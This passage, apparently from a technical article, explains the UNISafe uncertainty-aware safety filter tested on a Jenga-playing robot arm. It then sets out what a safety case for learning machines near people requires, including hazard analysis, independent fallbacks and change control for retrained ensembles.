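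X-MPSC, UPSi and PECTS have been tested only in simulation. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) report in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that a related filter with a neural ensemble has worked on a real robot arm. The arm played Jenga, pulling a block from a tower and placing it on top without knocking the tower down.

Their filter, UNISafe, works from compressed camera images, and an ensemble predicts how the compressed state will change after an action. UNISafe measures the ensemble's disagreement as

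spread of the combined prediction − average spread of the members' predictions,

where spread means entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If all the members make the same noisy prediction, the two terms are equal and the disagreement is zero. The threshold for acceptable disagreement comes from recorded runs that the researchers kept out of training.

UNISafe uses simulated runs to train another network to estimate whether the robot can still avoid both known failures and unfamiliar situations, and to train a fallback policy to avoid them. While the robot runs, UNISafe predicts the result of the proposed action and allows the action if the network's estimate for that result is good enough. Otherwise, it uses the fallback policy's action. It therefore doesn't have to solve a planning problem, though the fallback action may differ greatly from the proposed one.

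Seo and colleagues first tested UNISafe in simulation, where a reinforcement learning controller had to pull out the middle of three stacked blocks. The controller failed in 41% of 1,000 trials without a filter, in 30% with a filter that ignored the ensemble's disagreement, and in 20% with UNISafe, which takes that disagreement into account.

For the real arm, the researchers recorded 720 runs, including 90 in which the tower fell. UNISafe then intervened when a person operating the arm by remote control attempted erratic movements. The researchers also replayed 50 action sequences that had knocked the tower down, and UNISafe prevented more of these failures than the filter without the disagreement test. They show the failure rates only in a chart.

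These trials are evidence that an ensemble's disagreement can be useful on real hardware. But the proposed actions came from a person or a recording, so the trials don't show that an ensemble filter can protect a real robot while reinforcement learning changes its controller. Seo and colleagues assume that nothing disturbs the robot or its camera view, and they don't claim that the complete filter guarantees safety.

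### What a safety case requires

A manufacturer needs evidence about much more than a machine's filter before the machine can work near people. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles, requires a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

An important part of a safety case is the hazard analysis, in which engineers work out how the machine could cause harm. A filter enforces only the constraints it receives. The UPSi drone, for example, has to limit its roll and pitch angles but not avoid people, so its filter could certify level flight into someone. The hazard analysis should reveal the missing constraint. It should also cover dangers that no choice of action can prevent, such as a battery fire.

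The machine also needs a fallback that works when the filter fails. If the computer crashes or a sensor fails, the previous plan may be unavailable or wrong. A cart could have a separate timer that applies the brakes whenever a certified command doesn't arrive on time. Engineers can test this timer without understanding the ensemble. UPSi's last resort is to use the controller's unchecked proposal, which would be hard to justify in a safety case. A drone is harder to protect than a cart because it falls if its motors stop.

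Learning changes the ensemble, so evidence about one version doesn't automatically apply to the next. The US Food and Drug Administration addresses similar changes in its 2024 guidance on predetermined change control plans for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can seek advance approval for certain updates by describing the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks.

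A comparable plan for an ensemble filter could fix the size of the networks and the safety thresholds. Before installing a retrained ensemble, engineers would check its errors on new recordings, replay known dangerous situations and measure the longest computing time. They would also keep the previous version in case the new one performed worse. This procedure would be impractical during rapid training. An epoch in the UPSi benchmark lasts 256 steps, so at 50 steps a second, a program that updated the ensemble after every epoch would replace it about every five seconds. For work near people, it would be more realistic to finish training in a protected area and then test and install a fixed version of the controller and its filter.
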